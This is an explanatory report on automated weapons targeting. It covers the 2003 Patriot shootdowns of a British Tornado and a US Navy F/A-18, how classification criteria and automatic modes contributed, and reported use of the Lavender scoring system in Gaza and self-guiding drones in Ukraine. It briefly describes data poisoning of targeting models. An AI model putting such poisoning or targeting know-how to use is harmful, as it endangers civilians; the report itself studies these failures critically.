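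The software classifies an object by comparing its behaviour with stored criteria. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists speed, range, altitude, angle of descent and whether the object is flying in a pair. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry, adds the lack of an IFF reply.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software labels an object an anti-radiation missile if it flies faster than 400 knots, descends at more than five degrees, points within ten degrees of the battery and does not answer an IFF query. A fighter descending towards a nearby runway at 450 knots with a broken transponder could meet all four conditions. Raising the minimum speed to 700 knots would exclude the fighter, but also any real missile flying slower than that. Whoever sets the limits has to choose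 between missing some missiles and mislabelling some aircraft. The right choice depends on which missiles the enemy has and how many friendly aircraft are nearby.

The criteria programmed into Patriot covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. However, crews in the field could enter narrower criteria by hand through tables on their displays, according to McCarthy's (2013) MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*.

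The crew sees each track as a symbol that shows its class. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) draws on his time as a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battalion to describe how an operator uses a joystick to "hook" a symbol and begin identifying the object. The operator can also open a tab called track amplification data, which shows whether the object is moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. The computer can reclassify an object that changes course.

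The mode and the state of the launchers determine what happens next.

| Situation | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers on standby | No launch | No launch |
| Launchers ready, crew does nothing | No launch | System fires |
| Crew returns launchers from standby to ready | System waits for authorisation | First available launcher fires |
| Missile already in flight | Operator can abort it | Operator can abort it |

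According to Hawley, operators in automatic mode have few "decision leverage points" at which they can influence an engagement without stopping it. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use this mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to it against Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles because people could not work through the steps of such an engagement fast enough. Hawley heard several anecdotes from that war about Patriots nearly firing on friendly aircraft.

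### A Tornado that matched the description of a missile

The Tornado, serial number ZG710, was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The pilot had just begun his descent at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March when a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The system sent an IFF query and received no reply, so the crew fired. The missile struck the aircraft at just under 18,000 feet and killed both men aboard before they could eject.

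The British board of inquiry found that the Tornado's flight profile met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile as the aircraft started to descend. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

This was a class error, because other aircraft following the same procedures could have produced a similar profile. ZG710 was flying at the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem, and the people who wrote those procedures had not considered where the Patriot batteries were. On that route, a working transponder may have been the only thing that stopped the software from classifying a routine approach as an attack.

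Broad criteria make some sense for engineers who don't know where a battery will go, because missing a real anti-radiation missile could kill the crew. Planners in Kuwait knew much more about the threat. McCarthy argues that battalion headquarters could have radioed the battery narrower criteria for the crew to type in, but it did not. Neither he nor the board published the actual limits, so it is hard to judge how much the Army could have tightened them without creating a new danger.

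### A transponder that failed without warning

The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had most likely lost power because of a failure in the power supply. It rejected news accounts claiming that the crew had failed to turn the IFF on, having found evidence that the navigator checked the switches at the appropriate times. Certain power failures produced no warning in the cockpit, so the crew would not have known that anything was wrong and had no reason to use their procedures for flying home without IFF. The board also called the instructions for such flights misleading.

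Ground crew had tested the transponder's encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started and found it working. A British air-defence unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault. Yet the board found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any IFF query during the mission. McCarthy noted that air controllers commonly query aircraft entering their airspace and called for an investigation into why nobody had reported the lack of replies. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange a query and reply with a control authority after take-off.

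The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the crew had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The board concluded that the missing codes had made the accident more likely, and McCarthy describes Mode 1 as a second check that the battery lacked. That check would not have helped if the power supply had shut down the Tornado's whole transponder, because the aircraft could not have replied in Mode 1 either.

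The battery also had very little outside information. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. They received no data from other radars. The board thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise ZG710 as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. McCarthy doubts that they could have asked anyone in time, because messages through the neighbouring battery were slow.

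A single fault in the aircraft probably contributed to both of the crew's reasons to fire, the missile symbol and the missing reply. The software used a missing reply as one of its classification criteria, and the board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the missile label. The missing reply therefore appeared to confirm a label it had probably helped to produce. This is another common-cause error, and it would have been hard to notice from inside the van.

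### How the label gave permission to fire

Patriot batteries were in Iraq to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, they had no assigned role in defending against aircraft but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. Whether the crew could fire therefore depended on how the computer classified the target. Once it classed Tornado ZG710 as an anti-radiation missile, the crew could fire without asking a higher headquarters. The self-defence rule would not have applied if the computer had classed the Tornado as an unknown aircraft.

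The British board found that the crew had obeyed the rules, but that the rules were not robust enough to protect a misclassified friendly aircraft. The rules could have required further evidence that did not depend on IFF, such as a report from a different radar, before firing. This battery had no quick way to obtain such evidence, so the crew would have had to wait while a missile appeared to approach. Commanders could have avoided this delay by keeping the battery out of action until its communications equipment arrived, but they needed the battery to protect troops from missile attack.

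Published accounts disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The Cove reports three minutes between the aircraft being labeled a missile and being destroyed, which would include the interceptor's flight. The Ministry's figure seems the most reliable, since the British board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries.

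The crew had a minute to respond, and waiting might have saved the aircraft. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified ZG710 as its flight path changed. But the Army had taught crews to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. If the missile had been real, a delay could have killed the soldiers in the van.

It is unclear whether the battery was in automatic mode. The Ministry of Defence says the crew decided to fire and launched the missile, which suggests a deliberate action, but Hawley links both shootdowns to the Army's use of automatic mode. The mode may have made little difference if the crew accepted the label without question.

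American and British officials agreed that the crew had followed the rules but emphasised different causes. In a Pentagon news story, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the aircraft's transponder and found no negligence. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British explanation is more useful for preventing another accident, because better criteria protect every aircraft that flies past a battery, rather than only the one whose transponder is repaired. But the published British recommendations mostly concern IFF checks and coordination. The criteria were in American software, and the board could only ask British liaison officers to follow up on what the Americans did.

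### False missiles on the screens

Before the war, soldiers had seen Patriot display missiles that did not exist. Riggs was in a battalion's operations centre in Kuwait in February 2003 when the symbol for an incoming ballistic missile appeared. An employee of Raytheon, the company that builds Patriot, shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had come close to shooting down a Navy F-18.

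Commanders and soldiers said they had never seen such false tracks until they operated in Kuwait. An officer said his daily reports about the problem went to higher command. Raytheon's trainer could not make the system reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise telling them from real ones. An internal Army report, which the Army later posted online by mistake, described a similar problem at a battery in Jordan before the invasion. Nobody had shared that information with the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

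Riggs saw some of this himself, and the Army's report supports the central point. He had left the unit by 2 April, so he relied on unnamed sources for that day's events.

The loss of the Tornado gave pilots reason to fear the Patriot batteries. Two days later, SpaceNews reports, a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16. In what appears to be the same incident, the F-16's pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired on its radar, but nobody was hurt. White mentioned "steering clear of the Patriot batteries" in an email to his mother shortly before his death.

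### "Bring your launchers to ready"

Commanders responded to the Tornado shootdown by having batteries put their launchers on standby. The systems could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. According to Hawley, commanders wanted a "second look" at each target before a launch.

Semi-automatic mode would have required a human decision more directly, but Hawley considers it unsuitable for ballistic missiles because the engagement is too complex and leaves people too little time. Standby seemed to offer a compromise in which the computer did the fast work and a person controlled when it could start.

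On 2 April, White and another F/A-18 pilot were near Karbala, returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's account. One Patriot battery reported a missile to the battalion's command post, which also designated the track a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also detected it and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery's own position.

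Central Command said these reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The agreement between the reports was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the batteries were using the same kind of system. If a flaw in Patriot's software or interference between its radars had created the track, adding another Patriot could spread the error rather than expose it.

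The tactical director, the officer in charge of the air battle at the battalion's command post, then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the director only wanted to prepare for a possible engagement. The director either did not know or did not remember that the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. As soon as a launcher became ready, the system fired.

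Central Command instead states that the command post ordered the launch of two missiles, which implies that someone meant to fire. Riggs's sources support Hawley's account that an order to prepare the launchers set off an automated launch. Hawley's explanation of how the order worked is probably better because his team read documents from the Army's inquiry, but nobody can be certain what the director intended.

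Launcher status normally shows whether the equipment is prepared, but under the standby remedy commanders also used it to withhold permission to shoot. An officer could want the launchers prepared without permitting them to fire, and the system had no way to distinguish the two. In semi-automatic mode, his order to prepare the launchers would have left the decision to fire for later.

Standby also delayed the decision without giving anyone better information. By the time the director spoke, the predicted impact was only seconds away, and his screen still showed the same symbol that standby was supposed to give him time to question. Hawley later called standby "not a good solution" in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), and the Army eventually replaced it with a control that requires explicit consent.

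### Whether the false missile was the aircraft

Central Command concluded that the batteries had mistaken White's aircraft for a missile. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley instead attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar and argues that the system fired at an empty part of the sky. The interceptors were PAC-3s, a new type that hits its target directly and uses its own seeker in the last part of its flight. The seeker was searching for a ballistic missile when it found the F/A-18.

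If Central Command was right, the specification was at fault because an aircraft could meet the criteria for a ballistic missile, and tighter criteria might have prevented the shootdown. If Hawley was right, the error began as a sensor fault, and the automatic firing rule then caused a launch against a false object. Tighter criteria might not have helped in that case if the interference closely resembled a missile. Hawley's account has changed, however, since in 2007 he described the F/A-18 simply as misclassified.

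Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and longstanding critic of Patriot, suggested a way to combine the two explanations. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), he proposed that nearby batteries had picked up one another's radar signals and generated false targets, which the computers then matched to real aircraft in the area. He also thought that the interceptors were faulty and that they made large course corrections to reach the friendly jets when they should have searched only a small area around the expected target.

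Postol's theory fits the crowded deployment. It would also explain how operators could confuse an aircraft with a much faster missile, which Central Command's summary left open. But Postol was working from outside the investigation, and much of the best evidence was missing. None of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working, according to Riggs, who had often heard soldiers complain that the recorders broke down.

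About 100 miles further south, another battery faced almost the same decision at almost the same time. Riggs's sources said the symbol for White's lead aircraft suddenly changed from an unknown object to a ballistic missile. The crew had orders to launch, but the officers waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. They had more time because they were further from the front.

The next day, the screen at the battery near Karbala reportedly showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command post and had authority to shoot, but its officers held their fire. They no longer trusted the system, apparently because of the fatal mistake rather than the months of warnings before it. Sources told Riggs that the tracks were probably friendly aircraft.

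### The chance to abort and the proposed reprimand

An operator can abort a Patriot missile after launch, but nobody did so on 2 April. The Army's board of inquiry judged that, once the missiles were in the air, the tactical director had enough evidence to stop the engagement. It recommended that a general formally reprimand him for failing to do so.

Hawley called this an obvious example of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once it has happened. Investigators knew that the track was false and that an F/A-18 was nearby, so they could pick out the facts that mattered. The director had several reports of the same missile and a predicted impact on his own soldiers. To abort, he would have had to realise that his order had caused a launch, and then doubt a track he had just accepted, before the missiles arrived. Riggs describes the screens showing the target destroyed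 within a few seconds.

The actions of the crew further south partly support the board. They questioned a similar track without knowing how the night would end, so the evidence was visible at the time. But they had more time and had not yet launched. Their example shows that someone should have checked the flight data earlier, but not that the director should have aborted, and Hawley is more persuasive on that question.

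It is unclear whether anyone carried out the recommendation. In December 2004 a Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted". NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the investigation found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the published summary did not specify which ones. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, said he did not hold the young soldiers responsible.

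After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless one of its controllers approved the specific shot. There happened to be no more missiles to stop, but Hawley thought the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war, because controllers could rarely approve a ballistic missile engagement in time.

### Known faults that never reached the crews

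American Patriot units made 11 engagements during the main combat phase. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18 percent were fratricides. This figure is based on very few events, and it does not mean that a friendly aircraft had an 18 percent chance of being shot down. The rate alarmed Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre.

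In 2004 Vane asked Hawley's laboratory for help with what he saw as a lack of vigilance and an "absolute trust in automation" among operators. He described the operators' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic," and wanted to know how the Army had made such accidents almost inevitable. For a project called Patriot Vigilance, Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train.

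Hawley traced the problem to decisions designers had made years earlier. They had automated whatever they could and left the rest to operators, without working out what those tasks would be or whether people could do them. Operational tests repeatedly showed that Patriot misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully correct this in the software, and warnings about it did not reach the training courses or tactical manuals. The Army assumed without testing that operators would compensate.

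Patriot's reported success in 1991 made the Army less cautious. President George H. W. Bush told Raytheon employees that Patriot had shot down 41 of 42 Scuds, but a congressional investigation later put the number at no more than four of 47, according to MIT Technology Review. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about the risks of automatic mode, but he could not persuade the people developing the system and its training. Afterwards the Army reduced training and used less experienced crews. Hawley described Patriot's culture as one of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

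Training reinforced that trust. Units drilled soldiers in set sequences of actions and judged them on their performance. The Army's board of inquiry criticised these "rote drills" for replacing judgement. A crew could perform every drill correctly without learning when the system was likely to be wrong. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in the control vans and command posts, where they had to make the most difficult decisions. The board concluded that Patriot was too deadly a weapon for crews with so little training.

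Hawley calls the result automation bias, but he is careful not to blame the operators too much. On 22 March they did what the Army had trained them to do, which was to trust the symbol and fire quickly. A soldier who delayed would have had to go against his instructions for a reason nobody had explained to him.

This account convincingly explains why crews were unprepared, but it cannot show how much each cause contributed, because Hawley studied two accidents afterwards and did not compare these crews with better-trained ones. The training made a mistake more likely but did not determine what every crew would do. Crews from the same organisation engaged all nine of the ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and at least one crew reportedly checked a false track and held fire. Hawley's 1992 paper and the earlier test results show that people had identified the danger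 in advance, which makes his explanation less open to the charge of hindsight that he made against the Army. An officer on the investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war.

### The Defense Science Board's findings and the responses to them

The Defense Science Board's task force studied Patriot from August 2003 to June 2004. Its full report is secret, and the public summary is a few pages long. The task force called Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success", counting eight definite interceptions and one probable. It also identified three weaknesses behind the fratricides.

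Mode 4 of the IFF system performed very poorly. The task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem, which had appeared in many training exercises. It recommended repairing Mode 4 and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft.

Air defence units also lacked a shared picture of the sky. Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and airborne radar aircraft could not reliably exchange tracks or establish when they had detected the same object. A Patriot battery could therefore be "very much alone", as the one that shot down the Tornado was.

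Finally, Patriot's automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than the war the Army was fighting. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. With some 60 batteries monitoring so many friendly flights, even a very rare error had many chances to occur. The task force wanted operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

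The public summary records no dissent among the task force's members, but people outside it drew different conclusions. A Raytheon spokesman told SpaceNews that the report had confirmed that Patriot performed as designed, and stressed to MIT Technology Review that the problems with IFF and shared information went beyond Patriot. Both points are partly true, and the task force made the second one itself. But Patriot could perform as designed and still misclassify a returning Tornado, because the aircraft fit its classification criteria. Raytheon's response also did not address the task force's criticism of Patriot's own software and displays.

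Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, blamed software more than the public summary did. He thought Raytheon did not properly understand how its computers and programs behaved. Postol suspected faults in the radar and in the interceptors' homing, neither of which the summary mentions. The task force did not necessarily reject these explanations, because the public summary is only a few pages long and the secret version may discuss them. John Pike, who runs the research group GlobalSecurity.org, complained that the public material was "pretty vague".

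Critics also disagreed about the drawbacks of giving people more control. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, hoped the Pentagon would modify Patriot without slowing future operations, and argued that the system had probably saved hundreds of lives. Coyle believed operators could have more say in the decision to fire without adding much time.

Hawley welcomed the recommendation for more human control but doubted it would be enough on its own. In his experience, people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then intervening correctly within seconds. During a 2006 test of new Patriot software, after the Army had begun to revise the system, he saw crews make some of the same mistakes that had led to the shootdowns in Iraq.

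## Targets selected by learned models: Lavender and self-guiding drones

Patriot's designers specified the speeds, altitudes and angles of descent that the system used to classify an object as a missile, so British investigators could later compare the Tornado's flight with those criteria. Some newer systems instead use machine-learning models, which derive their criteria from examples.

Israeli intelligence officers say that software of this kind, called Lavender, marked people in Gaza for bombing. The Israeli military disputes their account. In Ukraine, drone makers are using automatic targeting against military objects on the front line.

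### Labels, features and thresholds

To train a model to recognize tanks in a drone's camera images, analysts collect thousands of pictures and label each one "tank" or "not a tank". They use examples because it would be hard to write a rule that covers every tank from every angle, including those caked in mud or parked under trees. A training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly agree with the labels. The model then gives each new picture a score, and the system treats the object as a tank if the score is above a threshold chosen by people.

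In the simplest kind of model, the score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each *x* is a feature, a measurable fact about the object such as its length or temperature. Each *w* is a weight that the program sets during training. An engineer who knew three features and three weights could work out what sort of object would pass the threshold. Larger models combine thousands or millions of numbers in many layers, and engineers can learn very little from reading them about which real objects would pass. They have to run the model on test cases instead, and the results cover only the kinds of case that someone included.

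People still specify the target, but indirectly, by choosing the model's labels, features and threshold. The labels determine what the model is trained to detect, the features determine what information it receives, and the threshold determines how close a match must be to count as a target. A different team may make each choice.

A wrong label in a training set changes the model's weights and therefore its scores for objects that nobody has labelled, whereas the wrong database label at Minab led to an attack on one building. One such mistake among thousands of training labels usually matters little, but many similar ones can shift the scores of a whole class of objects. Fixing this requires retraining the model and reviewing everything it has already marked, as well as correcting the labels.

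An enemy could cause such errors deliberately. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns of data poisoning, in which an adversary alters training examples so that the model consistently mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones, or the reverse. The operator would see nothing unusual, since the model would be working as it was trained to.

### How Lavender scored people in Gaza

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) is based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. All had served in the war and said they had worked directly with AI that produced targets. The article appeared in +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli sister publications.

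According to the officers, commanders widened the target class before any software did. In earlier wars, the army bombed militants in their homes only if they were senior. An officer had to cross-check the evidence against each man, find his address and establish when he was home. After Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, whatever his rank. That class included tens of thousands of people, and Israel had not routinely tracked the junior ones.

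The officers said Lavender gave almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Its training examples were known members of the two groups.

The commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had described a similar machine in a 2021 book under a pen name. His examples of incriminating features included belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. The book does not name Lavender, so Lavender may not have used these features. If it did, the war would have made the last two much less useful, because many civilians under bombardment flee their homes and lose or share their phones.

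A source who had worked with the data science team told Abraham that the team also used the term "Hamas operative" loosely when training Lavender, and included civil defence workers, who do rescue work. The training data included employees of Gaza's internal security ministry too. The source said this made Lavender more likely to select civilians once the army applied it to the whole population, because the model had learned from people with civilian patterns of communication. Other officers said it marked police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a name and nickname with a militant.

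Some of these cases were mistakes under any definition of an operative, but others were ambiguous because the army had not clearly defined the term. One officer asked whether it covers someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or someone who left years ago. A team that labels examples can settle such questions case by case without ever writing down an answer that a lawyer could read, as a written rule would require.

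### What the 90 percent figure measured

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found it 90 percent accurate. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. At its peak, the officers said, the system marked 37,000 people. A 10 percent error rate would mean about 3,700 were wrongly marked, although the article does not report how many of the 37,000 the air force attacked.

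The sample of 300 names was large enough that chance would shift the result by only about three percentage points either way. But according to Abraham, the staff checked whether each person was affiliated with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's ministries and police. Elsewhere he describes the other 10 percent as people outside Hamas's military wing. A police officer could be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to that wing. If the checkers used the same loose definition as the training team, the share of non-fighters was higher than 10 percent.

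The threshold also moved. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days without enough targets, they attacked people with lower scores because commanders kept demanding more. In an invented example, a threshold of 80 marks 20,000 people, of whom 18,000 are militants, so the list is 90 percent accurate. Lowering the threshold to 70 adds 10,000 people who resemble known militants less. Only 6,000 of them are militants, so the whole list is now 80 percent accurate. Once officers have used up the original names, though, every new target comes from the added group, where the software is right only 60 percent of the time. They might still think the system is 90 percent accurate.

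For junior militants, the only remaining human check on identity was whether the target was a man, since the armed wings had no women in their ranks. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checked dozens a day, and could often tell the target's sex from a voice. The check removed some errors and could also have indicated how many remained. If Lavender wrongly marked similar numbers of men and women, roughly one civilian man stayed on the list for every woman the officers removed.

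The officers said the army had in effect asked them to treat Lavender's output as an order, so an officer who trusted it was following policy rather than showing automation bias. Some defended that policy. One argued that a junior militant wasn't worth an analyst's time, and B. said he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Such a method is more consistent, but it also repeats its mistakes, and nobody was looking for mistakes among the men it selected.

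### How a wrong name became a wrong building

The score applied to a person, but the air force needed a location. The table shows how, according to the officers, the army got from a scored person to a location.

| Step | What the system assumed | How it could be wrong | Check for junior targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | The person resembles known militants | Loose labels, shared contacts or an identical name | Is the target a man? |
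| Phone | The number still belongs to the same person | He has given it to his son or brother | The same check, which a male relative passes |
| Presence | He is in the house | He has left since the alert | Sometimes a second look at his location |
| Other occupants | Pre-war residents, minus the share thought to have fled the area | Displaced families are sheltering there | No surveillance of the house |

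B. said that phones that had changed hands caused most of Lavender's mistakes. Surveillance systems linked each person to a family home, and tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", alerted an officer when a marked person seemed to be there. If a militant had given his phone to his brother, the brother's arrival at home could trigger the alert, even though the system had the correct phone and house.

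These errors affected everyone in the house. Three of the officers said the army attacked junior militants only with unguided bombs, to save expensive ones, and the unguided bombs usually destroyed the whole house. Two sources said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. That allowance was based on weighing the deaths against a military gain, but there was no gain if the man was a civilian.

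The estimate of how many civilians would die was also flawed. Abraham's sources said the software started with the number of people who lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents thought to have left. If half had left, a household of ten counted as five. That might be about right across a district but badly wrong for a single house, because people who flee one house may shelter in another. One source described bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

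Human Rights Watch (2024) found a related problem with tools that use mobile phone signals to estimate where civilians are. Israel had cut Gaza's power lines, and attacks had damaged the territory's phone network, so many people could not charge or connect their phones. Commanders could therefore conclude that a crowded area was nearly empty.

Delay also caused errors. In one case, officers knew a target was at home at 8 p.m., and the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. By then he had moved with his family, and two other families with children were in the building.

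In previous wars, intelligence staff checked after such a strike whether the target was dead and who had died with him. The officers said the army dropped these checks for junior targets to save time. Dropping them removed the best source of information about Lavender's real error rate and left only the sample from the second week of the war. With the checks, staff could have compared the dead with the names on the list and corrected the labels or raised the threshold.

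### The Israeli military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces, or IDF (2024), describe Lavender as a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. They call the claim that the software selects targets on its own "completely false". Under their rules, a trained analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. An entry in Lavender cannot be the sole basis for an attack, and commanders must assess the expected civilian harm of each strike individually. In a reply to The Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist" or having a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

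Much of this describes procedure, while the officers described what happened in practice, so both accounts could be partly true. The rules may require an independent examination, but a unit under pressure may spend only 20 seconds on it.

The denial that any system makes such predictions is harder to accept. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a system that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said that his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and that they had used the system in May 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. He also stressed that people made the final decisions, and the passages Abraham quotes do not name Lavender. Still, ranking people by their resemblance to militants is a way of predicting who is one. The IDF had also acknowledged in November 2023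 that it used "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to a press article in the AI Incident Database.

The officers' account has weaknesses too. According to Fortune (2024), +972 shared the testimony with The Guardian, so The Guardian's coverage does not provide a second set of witnesses. The officers also disagreed about timing. The army approved automatic use of the lists about two weeks into the war, but one officer said the mass bombing of junior militants ended after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. Another said the tracking list grew to tens of thousands only some weeks later. If the mass bombing ended that early, unchecked lists may have led directly to attacks on homes for only a short time.

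### Evidence published since 2024

In 2025 reporters obtained figures from a different intelligence database, whose existence the army confirmed. It named 47,653 people whom military intelligence considered active in the two armed wings, according to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*. By May 2025, when Gaza's health ministry counted 53,000 dead, the army believed it had killed about 8,900 of the people named. The IDF at first did not dispute the figures, then told The Guardian three weeks later that they were incorrect.

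The investigation's 83 percent covers deaths from every kind of attack, including bystanders killed alongside real militants, so it is not an error rate for Lavender, which the investigation does not mention. But the database could help to measure Lavender's errors. Sources said its names came from the armed groups' own documents, whereas Lavender marked people based on their resemblance to known members. Comparing the database with Lavender's list name by name would show how many of the people Lavender marked appeared in those documents. The reporters could not do this because they received only totals.

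More officers have since spoken in *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), a documentary about the bombing named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. According to NAZA Documentary, a website about the film, 24 intelligence officers testify in it. That is four times as many as in the 2024 article, but the same journalist found them, and some may be the same people. They are again anonymous, according to The Jerusalem Post's *'NAZA' documentary premieres in Venice with Gaza war claims*.

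Grobman (2026), in *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, objects that the film mistakes one part of the targeting chain for the whole, because intelligence and casualty estimates were only inputs to a commander's decision. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, doubts that the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. These are serious objections to claims about why commanders approved particular strikes. They matter less for Lavender, because an intelligence officer who says he spent 20 seconds on a name is describing his own work. A commander who receives a wrong name also has little chance of noticing the mistake.

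In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Kurz (2026) interviewed Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak about an analysis that found that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. Legal analysis cannot settle the disputed facts, but the sample results, the history of the threshold and the logs of how long officers spent on each name would settle many of them. The IDF's public explanation, last updated in October 2026, includes none of these records.

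The rise in the pace of targeting is less disputed. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, retells a newspaper account in which the chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck in about 48 hours, and the prime minister asked why it was not 5,000. The army did not have that many approved targets. By the 35th day it said it had attacked 15,000, or about 430 a day. That total includes buildings, which a separate system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", helped analysts find, and Lavender's exact share is unknown. Ben Daniel, who regards the campaign as genocide, argues that when approvals take seconds, a person's approval of each strike reveals very little about who is dying. His argument doesn't depend on Lavender's share. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly judged in 2024 that the army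 had used its AI tools more for speed than for accuracy.

### Munitions that search for radars

Lavender produced names and people still sent the aircraft, but some weapons find and attack the target themselves. The oldest of these in wide use are anti-radiation loitering munitions such as the Harpy, which target radar emissions. As it circles, the munition compares the signals it receives with stored descriptions, typically the radio frequency and the length and spacing of the pulses, and dives on a source that matches. People choose the signals, the search area and the time of launch, but nobody has to approve the particular radar it attacks.

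Engineers can write this class as a rule because air-defence radars produce distinctive signals that few civilian objects resemble. But the signal identifies only a type of equipment, not who owns it or what is beside it. Two opposing armies may use the same model of radar, and a cheap transmitter can imitate one. A crew that detects the munition may also switch off its radar, and the weapon then either breaks off or continues towards the radar's last known position. If the radar was on a lorry that has since driven away, a weapon that continues will hit whatever is there now.

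### Drones that guide themselves in Ukraine

Pilots steer many of the attack drones in Ukraine by video from an onboard camera. Jamming and obstacles tend to break the radio link as the drone descends, when the pilot most needs it. Terminal guidance works around this by having software steer the last stretch of the flight.

With the simpler kind of self-guiding drone, the pilot marks an object on the screen and the software keeps it in the centre of the picture until impact. The pilot has chosen that particular object, so a bad choice is an instance error. The software can add another error if it loses the object behind smoke and locks on to a similar one nearby.

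Target recognition software searches the picture for anything that fits a learned class, such as "armoured vehicle". A fault in the labels or the threshold is a class error, and every drone running the same software has it.

Ukrainian makers describe the second approach as limited. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in spring 2026 that automatic targeting captured "less than half of the targets" because the rest were camouflaged, according to an article on the Air Force Times website. He thought it suited large offensives, in which vehicles are in the open. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to the reporter said a human operator made the final decision to strike. Matviyuk said this was to protect civilians, but that his company wanted to rely on operators less and less.

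These are manufacturers' accounts of how people use their products, and "final decision" leaves open how long before impact the person decides. Suppose an operator confirms a lorry as the target from 800 metres away and the link fails at 500. The drone flies on, and nobody can call it off if a bus pulls in front. Designers could make the drone abandon the attack when the link fails. That would be safer for the bus, but it would let a jammer defeat every drone. Americans for Responsible Innovation call lost communications the strongest military argument for autonomy and also the situation in which an autonomous weapon's errors are most dangerous, since no one can intervene.

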